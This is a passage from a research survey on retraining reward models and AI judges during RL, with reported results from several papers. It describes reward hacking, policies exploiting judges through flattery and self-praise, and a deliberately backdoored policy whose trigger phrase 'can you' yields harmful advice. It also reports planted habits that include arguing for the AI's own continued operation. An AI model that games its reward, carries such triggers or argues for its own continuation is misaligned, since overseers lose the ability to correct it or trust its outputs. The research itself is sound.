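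The correcting signal is Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the reference. It makes very uneven mistakes. On a test set of 1,098 responses, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct (96%), but it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct ones (63%), because it rejects unusual formatting. Hong and colleagues therefore trust it when it says yes and ignore it when it says no. Each training step runs as follows:

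1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. Math-Verify finds the correct responses, and the method picks one at random.
3. An assistant model rewrites that response so that it reaches a wrong answer. Math-Verify checks the rewrite, and the assistant tries again if the answer is still right.
4. VerifyRM trains to score the original above the rewrite, with the same loss as an ordinary reward model.

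The table gives average accuracy in percent on five math tests, calculated from the individual scores that Hong and colleagues list. Their printed average for Qwen with the frozen judge is 38.91, but the five scores average 29.17.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| VerifyRM, frozen | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
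| Cooper (VerifyRM, updated) | 58.0 | 42.7 |

Around step 120, the frozen judge's scores jumped to nearly 1 and the policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test collapsed, even though the judge was given the correct answers. Under Cooper, which retrains the judge alongside the policy, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference between the two judges. VerifyRM scored 89.4% on VerifyBench before training, and the updated version stayed near 89.7% throughout. Hong and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that the updates were stable. But the frozen judge was nearly as accurate on that test and still failed, so the updates must have protected the judge on responses that the test doesn't contain.

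The comparison leaves the mechanism uncertain for two reasons. The wrong answers that the judge accepted never enter its training data as negative examples, because every negative is a rewritten correct answer. The judge also gets no correction on problems where Math-Verify accepts none of the 16 responses. Those are mostly the hard problems, where Lyu and colleagues found all of the exploitation they observed. Cooper still worked, at least in runs of roughly 200 steps on small models.

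It is also unclear how much the judge adds. Training on Math-Verify alone came within about half a point of Cooper for both models, a gap that a different random seed might erase. The result supports updating a judge when a reliable checker is available, but the checker alone then does almost as well. Hong and colleagues did not report a run in which the judge trained on its own verdicts about the same responses, which would have separated the effect of updating the judge from the effect of the outside signal.

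### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier with its own verifier

Mathematical proofs are harder to check than final answers because a proof can reach a true statement by invalid steps. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a judge for proofs. This verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and scores the proof 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound with minor gaps, or 0 if it is broken.

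To get the first labels, the researchers collected 17,503 problems from contest archives, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample of the proofs. The verifier's reward was one minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

This reward has a loophole, because a verifier can correctly give a bad proof a 0 while listing faults that don't exist. To close it, Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier, which judges whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. They trained it on a set of the verifier's analyses that experts had rated, whereas in Meta-Rewarding the model judged its own judgments with no expert ratings. After they multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's rating, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring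 accuracy. Because the same meta-verifier was used in training, the gain partly reflects how well the verifier learned to get high ratings from it.

In each iteration, the researchers first train the verifier, then start the proof generator from the verifier's weights and train it on the verifier's scores. They merge the two to make the next verifier. The judge is separate from the policy during policy training, but the two are closely related, so they are more likely to share blind spots.

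Keeping the verifier separate still matters. When Shao and colleagues had a generator write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to rate the proof as correct even where the dedicated verifier easily found faults. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the generator's reward, with a weight of 0.24 against 0.76 for the proof itself.

Each iteration needs labels for the generator's new proofs, and expert labeling became slower as the proofs improved, so the researchers replaced it with repeated checking. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times, and a majority vote of meta-verifier runs confirms or rejects the faults it reports. If enough analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, that score becomes the label. A proof with no confirmed fault gets a 1, and the pipeline discards unclear cases or passes them to experts. In the last two iterations, all labels came from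 this process. Shao and colleagues report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figure.

Repeated checking removes random misses but not systematic ones. If the verifier cannot recognize a certain flaw, a proof with only that flaw will enter the next round of training labeled as perfect. The expert labels from earlier iterations reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

Experts graded the final system's proofs on contest problems. It fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest. The system wrote 64 proofs per problem, checked each 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds, so the verifier heavily influenced which proofs the experts saw. The proofs of solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the system typically identified the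 real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that the verifier was still reliable on proofs selected for its approval, though it comes from only 24 contest problems.

Other results are weaker evidence. The system outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but its own verifier assigned the scores. Shao and colleagues didn't train a generator against a frozen first-round verifier for comparison, so we can't tell from the contest results how much of the success came from retraining the verifier.

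### Kimi K2: correcting the judge on one kind of task and using it on another

Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a retrained judge for tasks that have no answer key. The Kimi website gives math and competition coding as typical tasks that can be checked, and writing a research report as one that can't. On tasks like the report, the model judges its own responses by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics, and the rankings become the reward.

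The critic is first trained on preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep updating it on the policy's current responses to tasks that can be checked automatically. They expect that a critic that gets better at recognizing correct math or code will also get better at recognizing good writing. In the calculation above, $\rho$ is high for math and code and depends on this transfer for everything else.

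The critic's rules forbid opening with praise for the user and explaining why the response is good. The second rule targets the kind of self-praise that policies learned in the experiments with frozen judges. The rules also penalize disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", so Moonshot's developers warn that the rubrics may favor confident answers even when the question is ambiguous. A math checker cannot correct this bias because it rewards a right answer equally whether it is confident or hesitant.

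In July 2025, the finished model ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, where users vote between anonymous models. But the ranking reflects the whole training process, and the developers published no comparison between the updated critic and a frozen one.

### Changing the rubric instead of the weights

Developers can also update a judge by rewriting its instructions, since criteria that are informative early in training may become less useful and may not cover new weaknesses of the policy. *CriPO* (2026), which trains on fixed rubrics, lists both problems among its limitations.

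In GRPO, a criterion that every response in a group meets gives no information for ranking them. If the criterion is worth $w$ points, it adds $w$ to every reward and to the group's average, so it cancels when the algorithm compares each response with the average, whatever the value of $w$. For this reason, *RuACT* (2026) replaces such criteria with finer ones that together carry the same weight, and leaves the rest of the rubric unchanged. Other recent methods revise the whole rubric as the policy changes.

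A rewritten rubric can drift toward whatever the policy already does, so two of the 2026 systems keep part of the grading standard fixed. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model reads sampled responses, looks for rubric flaws that may have encouraged bad habits, and proposes changes. One example in its instructions is to deduct a point from any response longer than three paragraphs unless the user asked for the length. *AMARIS* also has an anchor set, separate from this adaptive rubric, whose text the system may not edit.

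*MetaRubric* (2026) compares each proposed revision with reference judgments on responses held out from training. A panel of language models makes those judgments from the original criteria, before seeing the revision and without access to the training reward, so a revision cannot change the standard used to evaluate it. However, the reference judgments do not correct biases that the panel shares with the judge.

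### The systems side by side

| System | What changes, and when | Correcting signal | Independent measure | Against a frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evolved reward learning | Reward model, over about three loops before policy training | 15% of the labels, then its own verdicts | Held-out labels, from people on two of four datasets | Accuracy 7.9 points above the frozen seed model; no policy comparison with it |
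| Self-improving VLM judges | Judge, over repeated cycles with no policy | Pairs with a known quality order | Public judge benchmarks | 0.51 against 0.38 for the starting judge |
| Cooper | Reward model, at every step | Answer checker and spoiled answers | Five math tests | 58.0% against 29.2%, and 42.7% against 24.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Verifier, once per iteration | Expert scores, then automated checks by verifier and meta-verifier | Experts' grades on contest proofs | Not reported |
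| Kimi K2 | Critic, throughout reinforcement learning | Checkable tasks | User votes on the finished model | Not reported |

Cooper is the only system in the table with a direct test of whether a policy does better with an updated judge than with a frozen one, the question that motivates the design.

### From checkable tasks to writing and advice

Cooper's judge had an unusually easy task because it could compare each response with a reference answer, which a judge of essays doesn't have. Hong and colleagues list their method's dependence on checking tools as a limitation. Without Math-Verify, the loop would have no source of correct examples.

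DeepSeekMath-V2 is a closer parallel because its verifier must find faults in several pages of argument without an answer key. However, experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid, and a single real gap is enough to make it invalid. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a piece of career advice is too blunt without either being wrong. Checking such advice repeatedly would measure the judge's consistency, because there is no correct answer for the checks to converge on.

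Programs can check some, but not all, of the work of agents that operate software, including the web agents trained with the WebRL framework. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* that these tasks often leave evidence a program can inspect, such as the page an agent reached or a confirmed database entry. They add that ambiguous goals and reward hacking remain problems. A program can confirm that an agent booked a flight, but not that a traveler would have chosen it.

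Whether practice on one task corrects a judge's errors on another depends as much on the kind of error as on the kind of task. A judge that accepts unsupported claims might improve through practice on proofs, since both require checking whether a conclusion follows. Practice on proofs seems much less likely to correct a preference for long answers, flattery or a confident tone, which are the errors that policies exploited in open-ended tasks in the experiments with frozen judges.

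To test transfer directly, researchers could update one copy of a critic on checkable tasks, keep another frozen, and measure how often each agrees with people about the policy's latest essays and advice. This would cost little compared with training a model such as Kimi K2. The published reports on the systems in the table do not include this measurement.

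## Experiments on shared and planted biases

In most of the failures described so far, a judge credited a worse answer. A refresh round can also go wrong when the labeler always picks the better answer, because a preference pair records which answer won but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this with a policy whose better answers tended to contain an irrelevant keyword. Human labelers are as vulnerable to this failure as AI judges. Other experiments have measured errors particular to AI judges, such as a preference for familiar text and mistakes that the judge and policy share.

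### A policy whose better answers carry a keyword

Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on two kinds of answer. One kind was accurate and safe and used the word "AI" in nearly every sentence. The other omitted the word and told the user to do harmful things without any warning. The model learned, imperfectly, to mix the two kinds when a prompt contained the hidden trigger phrase "can you" and to omit "AI" otherwise. The word appeared in 42.4% of answers to prompts with the trigger and in 11.8% of answers to prompts without it. On an ordinary mix of prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the rate was 19.4%.

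Hahm and colleagues then ran standard RLHF. The policy wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair. When two answers differed mainly in the keyword, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79.4% of the time. But in the training data, the keyword almost always came with the better answer. They also paid 20 crowdworkers to pick the best and worst answers, and the workers' choices on 993 prompts had nearly the same pattern.

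| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | GPT-4.1's pairs | People's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | No keyword | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| No keyword | Keyword | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Keyword | Keyword | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| No keyword | No keyword | 55.55% | 58.41% |

The reward model fitted to GPT-4.1's pairs acquired a preference for the keyword that GPT-4.1 lacked, scoring the keyword version higher in 76.9% of 1,000 new matched pairs. PPO against this reward model and DPO on the pairs each raised the keyword rate from 0.194 to 1.00. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, raised the rate from 0.20 with one answer to 0.60 with 16. The policy's win rate against its starting version also rose, so a developer tracking only the win rate would have judged the run successful.

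### Why correct labels do not prevent it

A small calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose a labeler gives a good answer 3 points and subtracts 1 for the keyword, and the policy writes only good answers with the keyword and bad answers without it. Whenever two answers differ, the gap between them is 2 points. The reward model needs a weight $a$ for quality and a weight $c$ for the keyword, but the pairs determine only their sum:

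$$a + c = 2$$

The labeler's true weights, 3 on quality and −1 on the keyword, fit the data perfectly, but so do weights of 1 and 1, which reward the keyword. More pairs from the same policy would not distinguish the two, whoever labels them, because quality and keyword always change together.

The refresh in this example meets both requirements from the first section, since its answers are current and its labels are correct. But it lacks the variation that matched pairs would supply, where the keyword changes and the quality stays the same. GPT-4.1's verdicts on such pairs mostly went against the keyword.

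Hahm and colleagues did not train a model on the crowdworkers' labels, so the conclusion that human labels would lead to the same result is an inference. It is a strong one, because the keyword was almost as closely linked to winning in the crowdworkers' pairs as in GPT-4.1's.

Further experiments confirmed that the link between keyword and quality causes the effect. When keyword answers were only slightly better than the others, best-of-16 still raised the keyword rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, the keyword answer lost more pairs than it won (9.21% against 5.74%), and the keyword rate did not rise.

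The hidden trigger was unnecessary. A policy that mixed the two kinds of answer on every prompt used the keyword 45.4% of the time. Best-of-2 raised this to 65.0% and best-of-16 to 97.2%. Always choosing a keyword answer when one was available would give about 70% with two samples, so the reward model's 65.0% was close to the maximum. Nine other planted habits, including promoting Tesla, spreading populist propaganda and arguing for the AI's own continued operation, also became more common under best-of-N.

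Independent reward models did not solve the problem either. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that score well on RewardBench. In matched pairs, these models preferred the keyword version only 13% to 30% of the time, yet the keyword rate rose with N because the policy produced few good answers without the keyword. One of the four, Skywork-Reward, gave answers with the keyword an average score of about −6 and answers without the keyword about −37. In the calculation above, even the correct weights give the keyword answer 2 points and the alternative zero.

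The biased pairs also affected policies without this link between keyword and quality. Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, against reward models fitted to the biased data. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the keyword rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. These increases are much smaller than the original policy's, so that policy's own tendencies seem to account for much of the effect.

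### Five refresh rounds with the planted bias

Hahm and colleagues also tested whether refreshing the reward model would remove the bias. In each new round, they sampled four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts from the best policy of the previous round, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and added the resulting pairs to the old ones. They then retrained the reward model and restarted policy training from the initial model.

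The keyword spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth, and the fifth suppressed most of the increase. However, the win rate also rose more slowly in the fifth round, so the smaller increase in the keyword came with a smaller gain in quality.

The composition of the data explains the slowdown. Once nearly every answer from the optimized policy contained the keyword, most new pairs had it in both answers and carried no information about it. Such pairs rose from 3% of the data in the first round to 65% in the fifth, while pairs in which only the winner had the keyword fell from 41% to 17%. These shares imply that the four later rounds added about 10,000 pairs. Roughly 480 of them ranked an answer with the keyword above one without it, and almost none did the reverse, so the new data diluted the bias toward the keyword but did little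 to contradict it.

In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, refresh rounds helped because the gold labeler marked down answers that the reward model had overrated. Here, the keyword answers actually were better, so the labeler agreed with the reward model.

Three reward models designed to resist reward hacking produced a similar tradeoff under PPO. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the keyword rate reached 1.0 and the win rate exceeded 0.9. With InfoRM and RRM, which try to filter irrelevant features out of the reward, the keyword rate stayed at or below 0.59 and 0.67, respectively, but the win rates reached only 0.64 and 0.70.

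Detection was also unreliable. Hahm and colleagues sampled 512 answers to each prompt and checked whether the answers' internal representations split into two clusters with different rewards. The test flagged about 56% of the prompts that contained the trigger, but more than half of all flagged prompts did not contain it.

The policy in these experiments was designed to fail, and most of its answers without the keyword were harmful. Ordinary training may never link an unwanted habit to quality this strongly, and Hahm and colleagues describe whether it does as an open question. The experiment with slightly better answers suggests that a much weaker link would still matter.

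### Judges that prefer familiar text

AI judges are also biased toward text they wrote. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat summarize 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one from another model or a person, without being told who wrote which.

For every pair of judges in the experiment, the rates at which each judge preferred its own summaries to the other's added up to more than 100%. If one judge picks its own summaries 60% of the time and the other picks its own 55% of the time, for example, they cannot both be right. Swapping the order of the summaries also reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time, so the researchers averaged over both orders.

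GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition. On one of the two article collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own, even when Panickssery and colleagues had swapped the labels. This supports the idea that recognition causes the preference, although the researchers say that a correlation can't prove it.

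Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' judgments with user votes on conversations from the LMSYS Chatbot Arena. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as judge also chose it in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). When people preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 chose that answer in only 118 of 278 cases (42.5%). The difference between these rates, 0.520, is GPT-4's self-preference score, the highest of the eight models tested. Three weaker models had negative scores, meaning that they underrated their own answers.

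Noise in the votes probably inflates that figure. GPT-4 was usually the stronger model, so even a low rate of careless voting would account for a large part of the 278 votes against it. If 5% of all votes went to the worse answer, about 100 of those 278 would be mistakes, and a perfect judge would disagree with them.

Wataoka and colleagues traced self-preference to perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Most of the open models they tested favored low-perplexity answers by about the same amount whether or not the judge had written them, and several favored such answers more strongly than people did. Self-preference may therefore be mainly a preference for familiar text. A self-judge that rewards what it would probably have written partly resembles the log-probability reward in the theory section, which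 made the policy's most probable answers more common whether or not they were correct.

Some self-preference is justified, since a strong model often writes the better answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified from unjustified self-preference by using math, factual and coding questions with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On the 500 math problems, when exactly one answer was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was correct 96.6% of the time.

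On math problems where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, however, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time. On factual questions the rate was 73%. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one, they chose their own answer more often. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this bias.

Prompting affects self-preference, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that a judge's response style and post-training data do too. The paper used the verdicts of three other language models as its gold standard, so a preference that all three shared would have counted as quality.

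These results do not transfer directly to a refresh loop. In many loops both answers in a pair come from the policy, so a preference for one author cancels out. A preference for familiar text does not cancel out, because some of the policy's answers are more typical of the policy than others. The problem Chen and colleagues found with wrong answers also remains. If a self-judge misinterprets a problem, it rates answers with the same misinterpretation as correct, and the loop trains on them.

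### Mistakes that judge and policy share

Using a different model as the judge removes self-preference in the narrow sense, but two models can still make the same mistakes. Suppose a policy and a judge each misunderstand 30% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, they both misunderstand 9% of questions. If their mistakes coincide, they both misunderstand 30%, and the judge has no basis for rejecting any of the policy's errors.

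Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap with a score that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

In the simplest version of $\kappa$, $c_{obs}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models with 90% accuracy would agree in this sense on 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. The full version, CAPA, also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

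Nine judges then graded free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own (average correlation 0.84). Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because accurate models resemble each other. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

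Among 130 models, the more accurate ones also shared more mistakes with models of similar accuracy from other developers. A panel of strong judges may therefore help less than the first section's calculation with nine independent voters suggests.

Goel and colleagues also ran a training experiment in which models with 7 to 9 billion parameters learned from labels produced by models with 1 to 3 billion. The larger models gained 7.4 points of accuracy on average, and they gained more on tasks where their original mistakes differed from the labeler's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the initial difference in accuracy. The experiment used a single round of fine-tuning on tasks with correct answers, so it doesn't show what happens over repeated rounds. Goel and colleagues add that the results are correlations, because nobody can yet make a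 model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

### Preferences passed on through training data

A judge and a policy can also become similar during training. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned two smaller base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other.

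If the judges had no bias toward their own students, the outcome of a match would not depend on which of the two teachers judged it. Li and colleagues score the difference with

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii} - \bar w_i}{\bar w_i} + \frac{w_{jj} - \bar w_j}{\bar w_j}\right)$$

where $w_{ii}$ is the win rate of teacher $i$'s student when teacher $i$ judges, and $\bar w_i$ is that student's average win rate under the two teachers. Suppose two students are equally good, but each wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other does. The score is then 20%.

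| Pair of teachers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These are averages over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. The score measures how much two judges disagree, so two judges with the same unjustified preference would score zero. The near-zero scores in the last row therefore do not prove that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 are unbiased.

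The bias was stronger for the smallest students in each model family, and it grew with the share of training data that came from the judge. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up surface features such as formatting, which the judge rates highly. They also found that the bias was strongest on subjective questions, for which refresh loops most often use AI judges.

The experiment trained students on the teacher's answers, while a refresh loop usually trains on the judge's verdicts, so the size of the effect may differ. The experiment does show that shared preferences can inflate a final evaluation, a concern raised earlier about GPT-4's scoring of the self-judging experiments.

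Only the keyword experiments followed a policy through repeated refresh rounds. The other studies above tested fixed outputs or trained something once.

| Study | What the researchers trained |
|---|---|
| Hahm and colleagues | A policy, with PPO and DPO, including five refresh rounds |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Judges, to change how well they recognized their own text |
| Wataoka and colleagues | Nothing |
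| Chen and colleagues | Nothing |
| Goel and colleagues | Nothing for the judging test, and one round of fine-tuning for the labeling test |
| Li and colleagues | Students, once, on the judge's answers |

A judge with a constant bias can push a policy further each round, as in the theory section's toy model, but the static studies do not measure how fast that would happen in practice.

### Biases that persist in reward models

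Reward models have their own persistent biases, even when developers have trained them to avoid those biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Four were recent and near the top of public rankings, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. The researchers tried to remove each bias with a linear correction.

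To build the correction for length, they took pairs of correct answers in which one was longer, and averaged the difference in the reward model's internal activations. This gives a direction $p$ associated with length. They then removed that direction from the activations $h$ of every new answer before computing its score:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

| Bias | Before correction | Effect of the linear correction |
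|---|---|---|
| Length | The DeBERTa model favored long answers, while several newer models penalized them | Reduced the bias |
| Expressed uncertainty | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with a hedge | Reduced the bias in all five models |
| Position of the answer | Every model favored some positions over others | Reduced the bias in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Models backed a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of questions they otherwise got right | Could not reduce harmful agreement without a cost elsewhere |
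| Style of particular models | Weak correlations, about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 | Classed as resistant to a linear fix |

The length result suggests that repeated corrections can create the opposite bias. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove a preference for long answers, and several of the models ended up preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues did not train a policy. Their test closest to real use was best-of-64 selection, where the length correction raised average accuracy on math problems from 62.1% to 62.8% and improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval for four of the five reward models. The combined corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

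### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A correction that passes such tests can still cause trouble in training. Several of the same researchers examined this in Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, where they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

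They ran 600 training steps with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated each setting with four random seeds.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

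The penalty shortened answers as intended and did not change accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

Cutting hedges is an obvious way to shorten an answer. At the strongest setting, the length penalty takes off 0.8 points for ten tokens of hedging, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty shifted optimization from length to confidence, which they call reward bias substitution. But stated confidence rose only slightly, and the experiment does not show how much of the lost accuracy came from overconfidence and how much from answers that were too short.

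Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot, in general, detect the problem. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, true reward and test data, but different starting policies. In the first case, the correction improves quality without shifting another bias. In the others, it improves quality but shifts another bias, shifts another bias without improving quality, or lowers quality without shifting another bias. Every score computed on the test data is identical in all four cases, even if the test uses the true reward.

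Developers can tell these cases apart by training a policy with and without the correction. They then need two measurements on the outputs of the trained policies $\pi'$ and $\pi$:

$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*], \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

The first is the change in true quality $r^*$, and the second is the change in an unwanted feature $\phi_j$, such as confidence or flattery. The proof assumes that developers know the true reward and have listed every relevant feature. Neither assumption holds in open-ended tasks, so the test can only rule out shifts in the features developers thought to measure.

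Few developers make these measurements. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, including two cases that the reviewers found by rerunning the methods. Twelve others reported better quality on a policy's outputs but did not track the other biases, and the rest did not measure quality on a policy's outputs.

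One of the rerun methods adjusts rewards for length. Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, where best-of-N and GRPO compare answers, it left three of the four recent reward models with a stronger correlation on AlpacaEval than before, and that correlation favored short answers. One reward model's accuracy on math problems fell by 3.6 points.

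A refresh loop that corrects one bias per round can therefore introduce a different bias for the next round to correct. Fresh samples contain the shift, but nothing in a short, confident, wrong answer to a factual question indicates that a hedge is missing, and a judge that does not know the answer may well prefer it.

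## Measuring judge drift and score inflation from round to round

A rise in the judge's average score can mean better responses, a more lenient judge, or a policy that has moved toward responses the judge overrates. To tell these apart, developers need to apply a standard from outside the loop to the current round's responses. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use "judge drift" to mean a fixed judge's loss of agreement with people, which they point out can happen when the cases it evaluates change. They study deployed chatbots, where the cases change because of users rather than training, as in a refresh loop.

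### Pairwise accuracy, kappa and recovery

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs on which the judge picks the response that people prefer. Guessing scores 50%. The result depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a judge gives both responses the same score on 60 of 100 pairs and picks correctly on 30 of the other 40. It is 75% accurate on the pairs it separates, but if the loop breaks ties at random, only about 60% of all the resulting labels are right.

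Like the similarity score in the previous section, Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For kappa, chance agreement is how often two labelers would agree if they kept their overall rates but labeled at random. Suppose a judge and a person each pass 80% of responses and agree on 84%. Chance agreement is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$, so $\kappa = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5$. If each passed half of the responses, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

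Kappa can fall between rounds even though the judge behaves as before. For example, a judge might accept 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. When the policy is right half the time, the judge agrees with the truth on 87.5% of answers and kappa is 0.75. If the policy improves until it is right 95% of the time, agreement rises to about 94% but kappa falls to 0.55. Reporting the two acceptance rates separately avoids this confusion.

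Best-of-n recovery measures what a loop gains from the judge's choices. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, defines it as the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[O_{judge}] - \mathbb{E}[O_{random}]}{\mathbb{E}[O_{best}] - \mathbb{E}[O_{random}]}$$

$O$ is the quality of the chosen response according to the reference labels. In Landesberg's example, four responses to a prompt have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Random choice averages 0.74, so a judge that gives all four the same score has a recovery of 0%. A judge that finds the best response on half of such prompts and ties all four on the rest averages 0.82, which is a recovery of 50%.

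### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Suppose a policy answers questions correctly half the time, and a frozen judge accepts 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Training then makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so the judge accepts 60% of them, but the policy still answers correctly only half the time.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's accuracy | 50% | 50% |
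| Right answers accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20% | 60% |
| All answers accepted | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Judge's agreement with the truth on current answers | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Judge's agreement with the truth on answers stored before training | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The last row stays the same because the stored answers contain only the old kind of mistake. The judge handles those as well as before, so a developer who reruns the stored test each round sees no change in the judge and a 20-point rise in the policy's acceptance rate.

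The acceptance rate can't distinguish score inflation from real improvement either. If the judge had kept accepting 95% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, a real rise in accuracy from 50% to about 77% would also have produced 77.5% acceptance, and the judge's agreement with the truth would have risen to about 91%.

Published checks often have the same weakness as the stored test. Yuan and colleagues measured 81.7% agreement with human rankings on a fixed set of human-written answers, and Liu and colleagues tested their judges on responses from models other than the policy.

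Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the same pattern in a self-judging loop. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K math problems, judged its own answers without seeing the answer key, and trained with DPO to prefer the ones it accepted. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy against the key stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. These rates imply that the judge's agreement with the key fell from about 48% to about 27%.

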